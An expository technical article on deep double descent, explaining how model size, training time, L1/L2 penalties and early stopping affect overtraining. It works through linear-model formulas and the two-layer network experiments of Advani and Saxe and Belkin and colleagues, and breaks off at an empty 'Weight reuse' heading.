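# Deep double descent and whether regularization suppresses overtraining in small neural networks

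## What is measured: model size, training time, test loss and overtraining

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit its training examples, then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Training a neural network for too long can also raise its error on new data, even as its error on the training data keeps falling. Advani and Saxe (2017) found in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* that this effect is worst at about the model size where the peak occurs.

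Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that researchers can derive the double descent peak rigorously for linear regression and a few closely related models, but that a complete theory for deep nonlinear networks is still missing. Much of the evidence on whether regularization (any change to training that discourages overfitting) suppresses overtraining therefore comes from experiments on small networks, and the answer depends a good deal on which quantities the experimenter plots.

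### The network and its size

A fully connected network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, z). Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers reduces to a single linear map plus a constant (Ye, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026). A layer's width is its number of units, and a network's depth is its number of layers. Some authors count only the hidden layers and others include the output layer, so a "two-layer network" in this literature usually has one hidden layer.

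Model size means the number of adjustable weights and biases. With d inputs, H hidden units and K outputs, each hidden unit has d weights and one bias, and each output has H weights and one bias, so the total is

(d+1)H + (H+1)K.

A second hidden layer adds a term of the same kind. With widths H₁ and H₂ the count is (d+1)H₁ + (H₁+1)H₂ + (H₂+1)K.

Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, sorted into 10 classes. With H hidden units, such a network has 795H + 10 parameters. To fit the data exactly, it has to reproduce 10 numbers for each image, or 40,000 numbers, and by a rough count it needs about one parameter for each. That comes to about 50 hidden units, which is where the peak in test loss appeared. The interpolation threshold is this smallest model size at which training drives the error on the training data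 to about zero. By the same arithmetic, Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes. Many of the networks people trained on ImageNet at the time had fewer parameters than that, which may explain why the peak was easy to miss.

The counting rule is only a guide. Wrong labels or more training examples move the threshold towards larger networks, and longer training lets a given network fit more data. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures size by how much data the whole training procedure can fit, which it calls effective model complexity.

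### Training and test loss

Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them to reduce the training loss, the average of some measure of error over the training examples. For squared loss the measure is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer. Gradient descent computes the slope g of the training loss with respect to each weight w and takes a small step downhill,

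w ← w − αg,

where α is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at a time, which is cheaper and a little noisy. An epoch is one pass through the training data. With 4,000 images and batches of 128, an epoch is about 31 steps, and the experiments on double descent commonly run for thousands of epochs.

Test loss is the same average error on data not used in training. Classification experiments can also measure test error, the share of test examples the network gets wrong. The two can move differently, because a network that becomes more confident in a wrong answer raises its test loss without changing its test error. Belkin and colleagues report both measures, but most of Nakkiran and colleagues' image experiments plot test error, so it must be clear which measure a claim about "the peak" refers to.

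Overtraining occurs when test loss reaches a minimum and then rises with further training while training loss keeps falling. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) similarly identifies overfitting by periods of training in which test error rises. Advani and Saxe point out that overtraining requires reusing examples, because if every step used a fresh example, each would be an unbiased step towards lower error on new data. With a fixed training set, later passes increasingly fit chance features of that sample.

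Fitting the training data exactly is not the same as overtraining. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) distinguishes the two for models past the interpolation threshold, which can have zero training error and still predict well.

Noise in the training data matters as much as training time. Label noise means wrong training labels, whether they were in the original data or the experimenter introduced them at random. Nakkiran and colleagues gave a chosen fraction of training images a random incorrect label. They drew those labels once, before training, so that each wrong label stayed fixed and the network could memorize it. When the target is a number, the usual measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise in the targets. Data with an SNR of 5 is fairly clean, while at an SNR well below 1, most of what the network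 could fit is noise.

### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

The textbook account of model size rests on an identity. Suppose the targets are y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ², and average the squared error over all the training sets one might have drawn. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the result as

expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ².

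Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth f(x). Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. No model can remove the noise variance σ². Small models have high bias because they cannot represent f, and large ones, on the classical view, have high variance because they fit noise. On this view the sum is U-shaped in model size, so the best model has an intermediate size, and a model with zero training error should predict poorly on new data.

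The bias-variance decomposition still holds under double descent, but variance does not always grow with model size. At the interpolation threshold, loosely speaking, only one setting of the parameters fits the training data, including every noisy label. A slightly different sample would give a very different fit, so variance is very high. Well past the threshold, many settings fit the data equally well, gradient descent tends to reach one with fairly small weights, and variance falls again. Zhao cautions that the second descent does not make larger models better in every case, because the curve also depends on the noise, the features, the optimizer and the regularization.

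*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces such peaks to an experiment on linear classifiers by Vallet and colleagues in 1989 and a theoretical result by Opper and colleagues in 1990. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) uses the older word, "peaking", for a peak that appears as the number of training examples varies.

There are two kinds of double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again. Model-wise double descent occurs as the model grows, with the peak near the interpolation threshold. Epoch-wise double descent occurs as a single model trains for longer.

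### Final loss, best loss and onset epoch

For a single training run with test loss measured after every epoch, the final loss is the test loss at the end of training, and the best loss is the lowest at any epoch. The onset epoch is when test loss first stops falling and begins to rise. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same run, though people often treat them as interchangeable signs of "overfitting".

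The peak in model-wise double descent is normally a peak in final loss. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it often disappears if training stops at each network's best epoch, though it remained in a family of convolutional image networks trained on a 100-class dataset with clean labels. The same runs can therefore show a tall peak if one plots final loss and a smooth decline if one plots best loss. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short summary of the same work, accordingly describes the phenomenon as appearing in training without early stopping or regularization.

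Final loss also depends on the length of the run, which is an arbitrary choice. Belkin and colleagues allowed up to 6,000 epochs, and Nakkiran and colleagues ran many of their image networks for 4,000. A network with no visible overtraining at epoch 500 may have overtrained substantially by epoch 4,000. Longer training can also have the opposite effect. In epoch-wise double descent, the test error rises and then falls again, and it can end lower than its first minimum, as Nakkiran and colleagues saw in some networks with 10% label noise. Stopping such a run at the onset of the rise would have been a mistake, even though the rise was real.

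Early stopping means ending training near the onset epoch. Because the test data should stay unseen, practitioners choose when to stop using a separate held-out set. The loss on that set fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so the network they keep usually has a slightly higher test loss than the minimum of the test curve. The lowest test loss in a published plot is therefore a slightly optimistic estimate of what early stopping would achieve.

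There is some theory behind the practice. For SGD on convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest level), Zhao bounds how much the loss at any test point can change when one training example changes. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a shorter run limits the influence of any one example. Neural network losses are not convex, so the bound is at most a reason to expect the effect there.

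### L1 and L2 penalties

An explicit penalty changes the quantity that training minimizes. Writing λ for the strength of the penalty,

L2: training loss + (λ/2) Σ w²

L1: training loss + λ Σ |w|

where the sums run over the weights. Some authors drop the factor ½ or exclude the biases, so the same λ can mean different strengths in different papers.

Under gradient descent the L2 penalty adds λw to the slope, which turns the update into

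w ← (1 − αλ)w − αg.

Each weight shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. The L1 penalty instead pulls each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, αλ, whatever its size. With αλ = 0.001, the L2 penalty takes 0.001 off a weight of 1 in a step but only 0.00001 off a weight of 0.01. The L1 penalty takes 0.001 off both, and the small weight reaches zero in ten steps unless the data pull it back. This is why the L1 solution sets many weights to exactly zero. (Ordinary gradient steps tend to overshoot and leave such weights hovering around zero, so a careful implementation sets a weight to zero whenever the step would carry it across.)

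Both penalties reduce variance by making the solution less sensitive to the sample, but they add bias by pulling it away from the values that best fit the data.

Weight decay shrinks the weights directly, multiplying each by (1 − δ) at every step. For plain SGD, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty when δ = αλ. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved that the equivalence fails for optimizers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. With an L2 penalty, the shrinkage term is divided by the same measure, so the weights with the largest gradients shrink least. No choice of λ makes the two methods equivalent. Their variant, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage outside the division, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the result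 as a uniform proportional shrinkage of every parameter. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) states that weight decay and an L2 penalty also differ for SGD with momentum, which keeps a running average of past steps.

These details affect how comparable experiments are. A weight decay of 0.0005 has different effects under SGD, Adam and AdamW. Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best weight decay gets smaller as the number of training steps grows, so a value tuned on short runs may be too strong for the long runs in which overtraining appears.

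### Lowering, delaying and removing

A regularizer can lower the peak in test loss across model sizes, delay the epoch at which test loss starts to rise, or prevent that rise. The table uses invented numbers for one network near the interpolation threshold, trained for 4,000 epochs.

| | Onset epoch | Best loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 200 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Lower peak | 200 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
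| Later onset | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| No rise | none | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Penalty too strong | none | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In a plot of final loss against model size, the "lower peak" regularizer would appear to work very well, although the network still overtrains from epoch 200. The "later onset" regularizer would appear to have no benefit, although it allows five times as much training before overtraining starts. If the experiment had stopped at epoch 800, the "later onset" and "no rise" rows would have looked alike. Only a long run can distinguish them, and even then it can only show that no rise appeared within the epochs trained.

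The last row is easy to mistake for a success. A penalty that keeps the network from learning much also prevents overtraining and removes the peak in test loss. Belkin and colleagues observe that regularization can prevent interpolation, and a network that never fits its training data has no interpolation threshold at which its test loss could peak. A flat test curve therefore counts as a success only if the best test loss is no higher than the unregularized network's. Checking this requires the training loss and the best test loss as well as the final test loss.

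## A linear network whose overtraining can be calculated exactly

Advani and Saxe studied a linear network simple enough that a formula gives its whole test curve. The network has N inputs, N weights w and no hidden layer, and it predicts the weighted sum w·x. A second network of the same form, the "teacher", has random weights with variance σ_w². The teacher labels P random inputs with y = (teacher's weights)·x + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ_ε², and the first network, the "student", trains on those P examples. Because the teacher is known, the student's expected test loss can be calculated without a test set.

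The SNR here is σ_w²/σ_ε². The examples below use SNR = 5, as do most of Advani and Saxe's plots for this model, and measure all errors in units of σ_w². The noise variance is then 0.2. No student can have a test loss below that, so the relevant quantity is the excess error, which is the test loss minus 0.2. The inputs have variance 1/N, so each example has a squared length of about 1.

The student runs gradient descent on the full training set with very small steps, which amounts to the equation

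τ dw/dt = yXᵀ − wXXᵀ,

where X holds one example per column and τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If every epoch is a single step with learning rate 0.01, then τ is 100 epochs.

### The error in one direction

The matrix XXᵀ couples the weights to one another, so the equation is awkward as it stands. Rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of XXᵀ removes the coupling. Each eigenvector is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue λ is the total squared length of the training inputs along it. In other words, λ measures how much data the student has about that direction, and its average over all directions is P/N. (In this section λ always means an eigenvalue. The strength of the L2 penalty will be g.)

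Write z for the student's weight along one direction and z̄ for the teacher's. Then

τ dz/dt = λ(z̄ − z) + √λ ε̃,

where ε̃ is the part of the training noise that falls along this direction, again with variance σ_ε². The data pull z towards z̄ with strength λ and the noise pushes it away with strength √λ, so z settles at z̄ + ε̃/√λ. The less data there is in a direction, the further the noise carries the weight from the truth. The full solution is

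z̄ − z(t) = (z̄ − z(0)) e^(−λt/τ) − (ε̃/√λ)(1 − e^(−λt/τ)).

Squaring this, averaging over teachers and noise, and starting from z(0) = 0 gives the error in that direction,

error(t) = e^(−2λt/τ) + (1 − e^(−λt/τ))² / (λ·SNR).

The first term is the error from signal the student has not yet learned, and it decays to zero. The second is the error from noise it has fitted, which grows from zero to 1/(λ·SNR), or σ_ε²/λ in the original units. The network's excess test error is the average of this expression over all N directions.

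Both terms change at a rate set by λ, and the limit of the noise term depends strongly on λ, being much larger when λ is small. In a direction with λ = 1, the error starts at 1, falls to 0.167 at 1.8τ, and creeps back up to 0.2, which is mild overtraining. In a direction with λ = 0.01, the error falls only to 0.95, at 4.9τ, then climbs to about 8 by 100τ and ends at 20, twenty times what it would be if the student had learned nothing in that direction.

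Setting the derivative to zero gives the onset time for a single direction,

t = (τ/λ) ln(1 + λ·SNR),

and the error at that moment is 1/(1 + λ·SNR). Cleaner data therefore justify longer training, though the time grows only logarithmically with the SNR. The training loss falls exponentially in every direction throughout, noise included. Advani and Saxe calculate that when P < N, the time needed to push it down to a given small value also grows only logarithmically with the noise variance, which may be why networks memorize wrong labels almost as quickly as right ones.

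### Why the small eigenvalues appear at P = N

Whether a network overtrains badly comes down to how many small but nonzero eigenvalues its training data have. For random inputs in the limit of large N and P, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, a standard result on the eigenvalues of random matrices, gives the answer. With the inputs scaled as above, the nonzero eigenvalues have density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ), between λ₋ = (√(P/N) − 1)² and λ₊ = (√(P/N) + 1)².

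When P < N, a further fraction 1 − P/N of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because P examples cannot span N directions.

The lower edge λ₋ determines whether the final error is finite. It is 0.17 with twice as many examples as weights and 0.09 with half as many, leaving a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue in both cases. At P = N the gap closes. The density near zero becomes 1/(π√λ), which grows without limit as λ approaches zero, and about 6% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01. The average of 1/λ is then infinite, and so is the final error.

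The reason is geometric. A random vector of length 1 has, on average, only 1/N of its squared length along any particular direction. If N − 1 examples already span every direction except one, the next example therefore gives the last direction an eigenvalue of about 1/N or less, which is 0.01 in a network with 100 weights. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, describes the new example as adding to the rank of the data in a very fragile way. Further examples add length along the weak direction, and its eigenvalue grows. If there are far more weights than examples, random examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each contributes its own direction with an eigenvalue near 1, and no weak directions arise.

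A peak requires more than small eigenvalues. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* breaks the prediction error of linear regression into factors and finds that the peak also needs test inputs that extend along the weak directions, and training targets that the best possible linear model cannot fit exactly. On three real datasets, the peak at the threshold shrank or vanished when the smallest singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues) were removed, when the test inputs were confined to the strong directions, and when a linear model's own predictions replaced the targets. The last result means that even a deterministic target counts as noisy if the model lacks the right inputs or has the wrong form.

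At P = N, overtraining damage also appears slowly. By time t, the network has fit noise only along directions with λ above roughly τ/t. Given the density of eigenvalues near zero, the noise part of the error therefore grows roughly as the square root of training time. At SNR = 5, the excess error is about 0.6 at 20τ and about 4 at 1,000τ, and quadrupling the run from there roughly doubles it. The peak in final loss keeps growing until the run is long enough for the network to fit noise along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue of the actual, finite dataset.

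Nakkiran sets out the errors at the end of an infinitely long run. With more examples than weights, the excess error is σ_ε²/(P/N − 1). With fewer, it is

(1 − P/N) σ_w² + σ_ε² (P/N)/(1 − P/N).

The table gives their values at SNR = 5. Its last column uses Advani and Saxe's closed formula for a network with the best possible L2 penalty.

| Weights per example (N/P) | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Final excess error, no penalty | Final excess error, best L2 penalty |
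|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.91 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 0.36 |
| 1.11 | 0.003 | 1.9 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Beyond the threshold, two things limit overtraining in the larger network. First, the N − P directions with zero eigenvalue receive no gradient, so the student's weights there never move and cannot absorb noise. Advani and Saxe call this the frozen subspace. Every individual weight still changes during training, so the frozen combinations are visible only in the rotated coordinates. Second, in the directions that do learn, the smallest eigenvalue moves further from zero as N grows, which lowers the limit on how much noise the weights can absorb. With four weights per example, the final error is within 0.02 of the best error achieved with L2 regularization, and overtraining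 has practically disappeared without any regularization.

However, the error itself is not better at that size. It reaches a minimum of about 0.69 near 1.8 weights per example, then rises again towards 1. Adding a weight to this model also adds an input and a teacher weight that the student must learn from the same P examples, so the task grows along with the network. At N = 4P, three quarters of the directions are frozen, and the student learns nothing about the teacher in those directions. The linear model explains why overtraining peaks and then fades, but it is a less reliable guide to the best network size. Advani and Saxe's simulations with a nonlinear hidden layer hold the task fixed while the network grows.

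Simulations with N = 300, at P/N of one half, one and two, closely matched the predicted training and test curves. Most independent inputs without heavy tails have the same eigenvalue distribution as normally distributed inputs, so the data need not be normally distributed. Correlated inputs have a different eigenvalue distribution, and the formula for each direction must then be averaged over that distribution instead.

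### Adding an L2 penalty

Advani and Saxe give the onset time only for training without a penalty. Their equations extend to the penalized case in a few lines. Add (g/2)Σw² to half the summed squared error, and the equation for one direction becomes

τ dz/dt = λz̄ + √λ ε̃ − (λ + g)z.

Starting from zero, its solution is z(t) = c(t)(λz̄ + √λ ε̃), where

c(t) = (1 − e^(−(λ+g)t/τ)) / (λ + g).

All the effects of time and penalty are now in the single number c, which begins at 0 and climbs towards 1/(λ + g). The expected error is

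error = (1 − λc)² + λc²g*, with g* = 1/SNR,

which is a parabola in c with its lowest point at c = 1/(λ + g*).

If g is smaller than g*, then c climbs past the lowest point and the error turns upward. If g equals g*, then c approaches the lowest point and never gets beyond it. A larger g stops c short of it. Solving for the moment when c reaches 1/(λ + g*) gives the onset time:

t = τ ln[(λ + g*)/(g* − g)] / (λ + g).

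At g = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula. The time increases with g, because a stronger penalty makes c smaller at every moment, and the time becomes infinite at g = g*. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) gives a formula for the error in each direction, and that error reaches its minimum under the same condition.

With SNR = 5, g* is 0.2. The table gives onset times in units of τ for a direction with plenty of data and one with very little, along with the final errors. The last column is the average over all directions for a network exactly at the threshold.

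| Penalty g | Onset, λ = 1 | Onset, λ = 0.01 | Final error, λ = 1 | Final error, λ = 0.01 | Final excess error, whole network at P = N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 0.200 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 0.174 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.15 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 0.168 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | none | none | 0.167 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Half the optimal penalty delays the onset of overtraining by only 26% at λ = 1 and 38% at λ = 0.01, but it removes nearly all of the damage. In the direction with λ = 0.01, the final error is 0.99 instead of 20. The error still rises slightly after the onset in each direction.

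The lowest error in a single direction is g*/(λ + g*) for every g up to g*. A penalty in this range therefore changes when the student reaches its best weight and how far it overshoots afterwards, but not the error at that weight. A penalty above g* also prevents overtraining, but it raises the lowest error the student reaches. With g = 1, the error in the direction with λ = 1 falls steadily to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.20 it would end at with no penalty and unlimited overtraining.

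The network's test loss is an average over the directions, so when g is at least g*, it falls throughout training because the loss in every direction does. Below g*, the loss in each direction eventually starts to rise. The directions with the least data turn last, no later than τ ln[g*/(g* − g)]/g. At SNR = 5 that limit is 5τ with no penalty and 6.9τ with g = 0.1. After it, the test loss of any such network can only rise, whatever the ratio of examples to weights. For ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, Stark and Steinberger proved that test loss falls at every step when the penalty is at least the optimal one, provided the learning rate is not too large and the teacher's weights favour no particular direction.

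When the penalty is added to the loss averaged over the P examples, g corresponds to a penalty strength of 2g/P. For 1,000 examples at SNR = 5, the optimal strength is 0.0004. This value assumes inputs scaled to length 1 and depends on the noise level, which nobody knows exactly for real data.

Much of this was known by the early 1990s. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, added weight decay to the same linear model and found that the best strength is the noise variance divided by the variance of the teacher's weights, which is g*. This strength does not depend on the eigenvalues, so the same penalty is best in every direction. They also proved that in directions without data, any penalty, however small, eventually shrinks the student's weights to zero, and that zero is the best choice on average when the teacher is unknown.

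For nonlinear networks, they argued from a linear approximation around a solution, which is valid only when the errors in the targets are small. They then tried weight decay on NetTalk, a task of converting English spelling into speech sounds. The network had 40 hidden units and about 8,400 weights, and it trained on between 400 and 5,000 words for 300 epochs. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 unseen words, and it lowered the share of wrong sounds by less. It reduced both the final loss and the best loss reached during training. The lower best loss would not be expected from the single-direction formula, but with many directions no single stopping time is right for all of them, so a penalty can improve the best loss too.

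### Early stopping as a penalty that varies by direction

Early stopping and the L2 penalty both work by keeping c small, so for a single direction they are interchangeable. Stopping at the onset time without a penalty gives exactly the same error as training forever with g*. Advani and Saxe note that if each direction could be stopped separately, early stopping would match optimal L2 for the whole network.

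All the weights stop training at the same epoch, so each direction cannot stop at its own best time. At SNR = 5, a direction with λ = 4 should stop at 0.8τ and one with λ = 0.01 at 4.9τ. The error at the best single stopping time was still within 3% of the error with optimal L2 at every ratio of examples to weights that Advani and Saxe plotted. The difference was largest near P = N, where the eigenvalues are most spread out.

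A result from Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, helps to explain why the loss is so small. They showed that stopping at time t gives exactly the solution of a penalized problem in which each direction has its own penalty. In the notation here (with τ = 1) that penalty is

λ / (e^(λt) − 1).

For stopping at 5τ, this penalty is 0.195 in the direction with λ = 0.01, almost exactly g*. It is only 0.007 in the direction with λ = 1 and practically zero at λ = 4. Early stopping penalizes the directions that need it and barely penalizes those with enough data, where the penalty makes little difference anyway.

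Ali and colleagues also proved that, for any set of inputs and averaged over random teachers, the excess error at the best stopping time is at most 1.22 times that of the best L2 penalty. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.0036. Stark and Steinberger proved that the ratio is always above 1, except in trivial cases such as when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. So the best L2 penalty is better in principle, but the difference would be hard to detect in most experiments.

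That ranking depends heavily on the teacher. If the teacher's weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, no training method can have a lower expected test loss than the tuned L2 penalty, but real tasks need not resemble that case. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with L2 for every teacher separately, without averaging over teachers. Gradient descent with a suitable stopping time is never worse than L2 by more than a constant factor, while for some teachers even the best-tuned L2 penalty is worse than gradient descent by a factor that keeps growing with the number of examples.

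Based on the formulas above, the difference seems to come from how much the L2 penalty shrinks the strong directions. In a direction with λ = 4, a penalty of 0.2 permanently removes 5% of the teacher's weight, whereas gradient descent has learned all but a few billionths of it by 5τ. That 5% matters when most of the signal is in the strong directions. Using the linear model as proof that L2 beats early stopping therefore relies on the assumption that the teacher has no preferred directions.

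### Large initial weights and deeper networks

The numbers so far assume that the weights start at zero. If they instead start at random values with variance σ₀², the signal term in the error for each direction becomes (1 + σ₀²/σ_w²) e^(−2λt/τ), because training must remove the student's initial weights as well as learn the teacher's. This does little harm where data are plentiful. With initial weights as large as the teacher's, the best error at λ = 1 rises from 0.167 to 0.182. The initial weights never decay in the frozen subspace, and at λ = 0.01 the optimal stopping time comes long before they have decayed, so the best error there rises from 0.95 to 1.82.

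Without a penalty, large initial weights increase the error when data are scarce, whether or not training stops early. Advani and Saxe estimated this effect at high SNR, using an L2 formula to approximate early stopping. In their estimate, the excess error grows in proportion to σ₀² + σ_w² when there are fewer examples than weights, in proportion to the square root of that sum when the numbers are equal, and hardly at all when there are more examples than weights.

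By contrast, an explicit L2 penalty shrinks the weights in every direction, including the frozen ones, where the initial weights decay as e^(−gt/τ), as Krogh and Hertz had noted. With g = 0.2, the contribution of these weights to the error falls by a factor of about seven every 5τ. Large initial weights still raise the error of a short run with a penalty, but their effect disappears in a long one. The threshold for overtraining stays at g*, because the contribution of the initial weights can only fall. When the initial weights are large, a penalty and a stopping rule are therefore no longer substitutes for each other.

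Adding layers to a linear network changes the speed of learning more than its pattern. Advani and Saxe showed that when a linear network with several layers and a single output starts from small weights, its dynamics reduce to the one-layer equations multiplied by a factor u(t), which is the same for all directions. Early on u is small, so the loss plateaus before it drops. The network still learns directions with small eigenvalues last and does not learn those with zero eigenvalues. Simulations of the full networks matched the reduced equations closely. Choosing the initial weights of a deep network involves a tradeoff that the single-layer model does not have, because small weights lengthen the plateau and large ones raise the final error when data are scarce.

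## Two-layer networks trained without regularization

A network with a hidden layer can be made larger without changing its task, unlike the linear model. Advani and Saxe used such networks to test whether overtraining is still worst when the number of trained weights equals the number of examples. They had no formula for the nonlinear case, so they relied on simulations.

### Students of a 30-unit teacher

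The teacher was a network with 15 inputs, a hidden layer of 30 ReLU units and a single output, all with random weights. It labelled 300 random inputs, and Advani and Saxe added noise at an SNR of 1, compared with 5 in most of their linear plots. The students had the same form but H hidden units, with H ranging from one to many thousands. Advani and Saxe trained them on squared loss without a penalty for between 75,000 and 150,000 epochs and averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

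In one version of the experiment, the hidden weights stayed at their random starting values and only the output weights were trained. The student was therefore a linear model whose inputs were the H hidden-unit outputs. The linear theory predicts a threshold at H = 300, where there is one trained weight per example, and overtraining did peak near there. Advani and Saxe also computed the eigenvalues of the hidden-layer outputs in a separate setup with 1,000 examples and 100 inputs. There was a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue with 500 or 2,000 hidden units, but it closed with 1,000, much as in the linear model. Unlike the linear model, the network also had a cluster of 100 much larger eigenvalues, which matter little here because overtraining comes from the small ones.

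In the other version, both layers were trained. Each hidden unit has 15 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and Advani and Saxe's count includes no biases, so a student with H hidden units has 16H parameters. Setting 16H = 300 gives H = 18.75. The overtraining peak moved to about 19 units, roughly the size at which the training error first reached zero in long runs.

| | Only the output layer trains | Both layers train |
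|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | H | 16H |
| Overtraining peaks at | about 300 units | about 19 units |
| Lowest final loss at | about 60 units | about 5 units |
| Large networks that do well with early stopping | 16,326 units, the best and largest tried | 34,430 units |
| Test loss at the peak as training continues | grows without limit | levels off at a high value |

Advani and Saxe found no network size at which adding hidden units began to hurt performance when they used early stopping. The student with 16,326 hidden units had the lowest best loss of all, although it had 544 times as many hidden units as the teacher and 54 times as many as there were examples. The student with 34,430 hidden units still predicted well with over half a million weights and only 300 examples. Both results depended on small initial weights.

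Ranking the same students by final loss leads to the opposite choice. The best students by this measure had about 60 trained weights in one version and 80 in the other, roughly a quarter of the number of examples. A five-unit student cannot represent a 30-unit teacher. A fully trained student with the teacher's 30 units would have 480 weights, not far past the peak, so knowing the teacher's architecture would not have helped someone who planned to train for 100,000 epochs.

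Small networks had an advantage late in training because of the noise. Advani and Saxe repeated the experiment with the fixed hidden layer at SNRs of 0.01 and 10, and found that overtraining grew roughly in proportion to 1/SNR. At an SNR of 10, the 16,326-unit student had the lowest final loss of any size, and early stopping hardly improved it. At 0.01, where the labels are almost pure noise, smaller students ended with a lower loss than the largest ones. Test loss fell again beyond the peak in both cases, but it fell below its first minimum only on the cleaner data.

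Advani and Saxe, with Haim Sompolinsky for the 2020 journal version, explained this by splitting the final loss of a student with a fixed hidden layer into three parts. The approximation error remains even with the best possible output weights. The null-space error comes from directions in which the data provide no gradient, and exists only when there are more hidden units than examples. The rest is overfitting error, which has a large peak at the threshold. With 50 training examples, label noise raises the overfitting error more in a student with 200 units than in one with 10.

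As in linear regression, the error can peak even when all the labels are correct, because whatever the student cannot represent acts as noise. With a noise-free 20-unit teacher and 50 examples, the overfitting error still peaked at 50 hidden units. This matters for handwritten digits, whose labels are nearly all correct.

### Sevens and nines

Advani and Saxe then trained networks to tell sevens from nines in 1,024 images from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, again using squared error, with targets of +1 and −1. They report the same pattern, with overtraining worst when the number of parameters matches the number of examples. The largest networks had the lowest test loss even at the end of training, as one would expect if clean digits behave like high-SNR data.

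The peak was much weaker than in the teacher experiments. Advani and Saxe attribute this to limited computing, which restricted them to 5,000 epochs and at most 1,740 hidden units. When only the output layer trains, the threshold is at 1,024 units, so the largest network was only 1.7 times that size. When both layers train, each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so the threshold would be at 1,024/785 ≈ 1.3 hidden units. That leaves almost no smaller networks in which test loss could fall before it rises. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the weights from pixels that are blank in every image never change. The journal version accordingly refers to "effective parameters" here. The experiment is decent evidence that large unregularized networks do well on clean digits, but weak evidence about the location of the peak.

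### Ten outputs and 50 hidden units

Belkin and colleagues published their first version a little over a year after Advani and Saxe's, and acknowledged that Advani and Saxe, among others, had already seen the transition in neural networks. They added the name "double descent", a single curve joining the textbook U to the second descent, and evidence that this curve also appears in random forests, boosting and models with random features. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues credit them with making the term commonplace in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022).

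For their ten-digit MNIST networks, Belkin and colleagues set the target to 1 for the correct digit's output and 0 for the other nine. They trained with squared loss and SGD with momentum, added no penalty, and averaged five runs. If the threshold falls roughly where there is one parameter per number to fit, then 795H + 10 = 40,000, where H is the number of hidden units, so H ≈ 50.3. The predicted threshold therefore lies between 50 hidden units (39,760 parameters) and 51 (40,555 parameters).

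The number of outputs multiplies the threshold because squared loss reaches zero only if every output matches its target on every image. When the hidden layer is fixed, each output has its own weights, so training amounts to ten separate regressions on the same 4,000 images. Each regression needs about 4,000 weights to fit exactly, so the network needs about 4,000 hidden units and 40,000 trained weights in total. If the hidden weights are trained too, they count towards the total, and about 50 hidden units are enough. The sevens-and-nines task had a single output, so its multiplier was one.

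When the hidden weights are trained, the count is only a heuristic. Nonlinear equations can lack a solution even when there are enough unknowns, and gradient descent can fail to find a solution that exists. Classification error on the training images can also reach zero in a smaller network than squared loss does, because the correct output only has to be the largest of the ten, not match its target.

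Besides the MNIST peak, Belkin and colleagues saw one at the predicted place in networks trained to tell cats from dogs in images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The peak was narrow, and they suggest that experimenters who test only network sizes on either side of it could conclude that larger networks are simply better.

### Weight reuse

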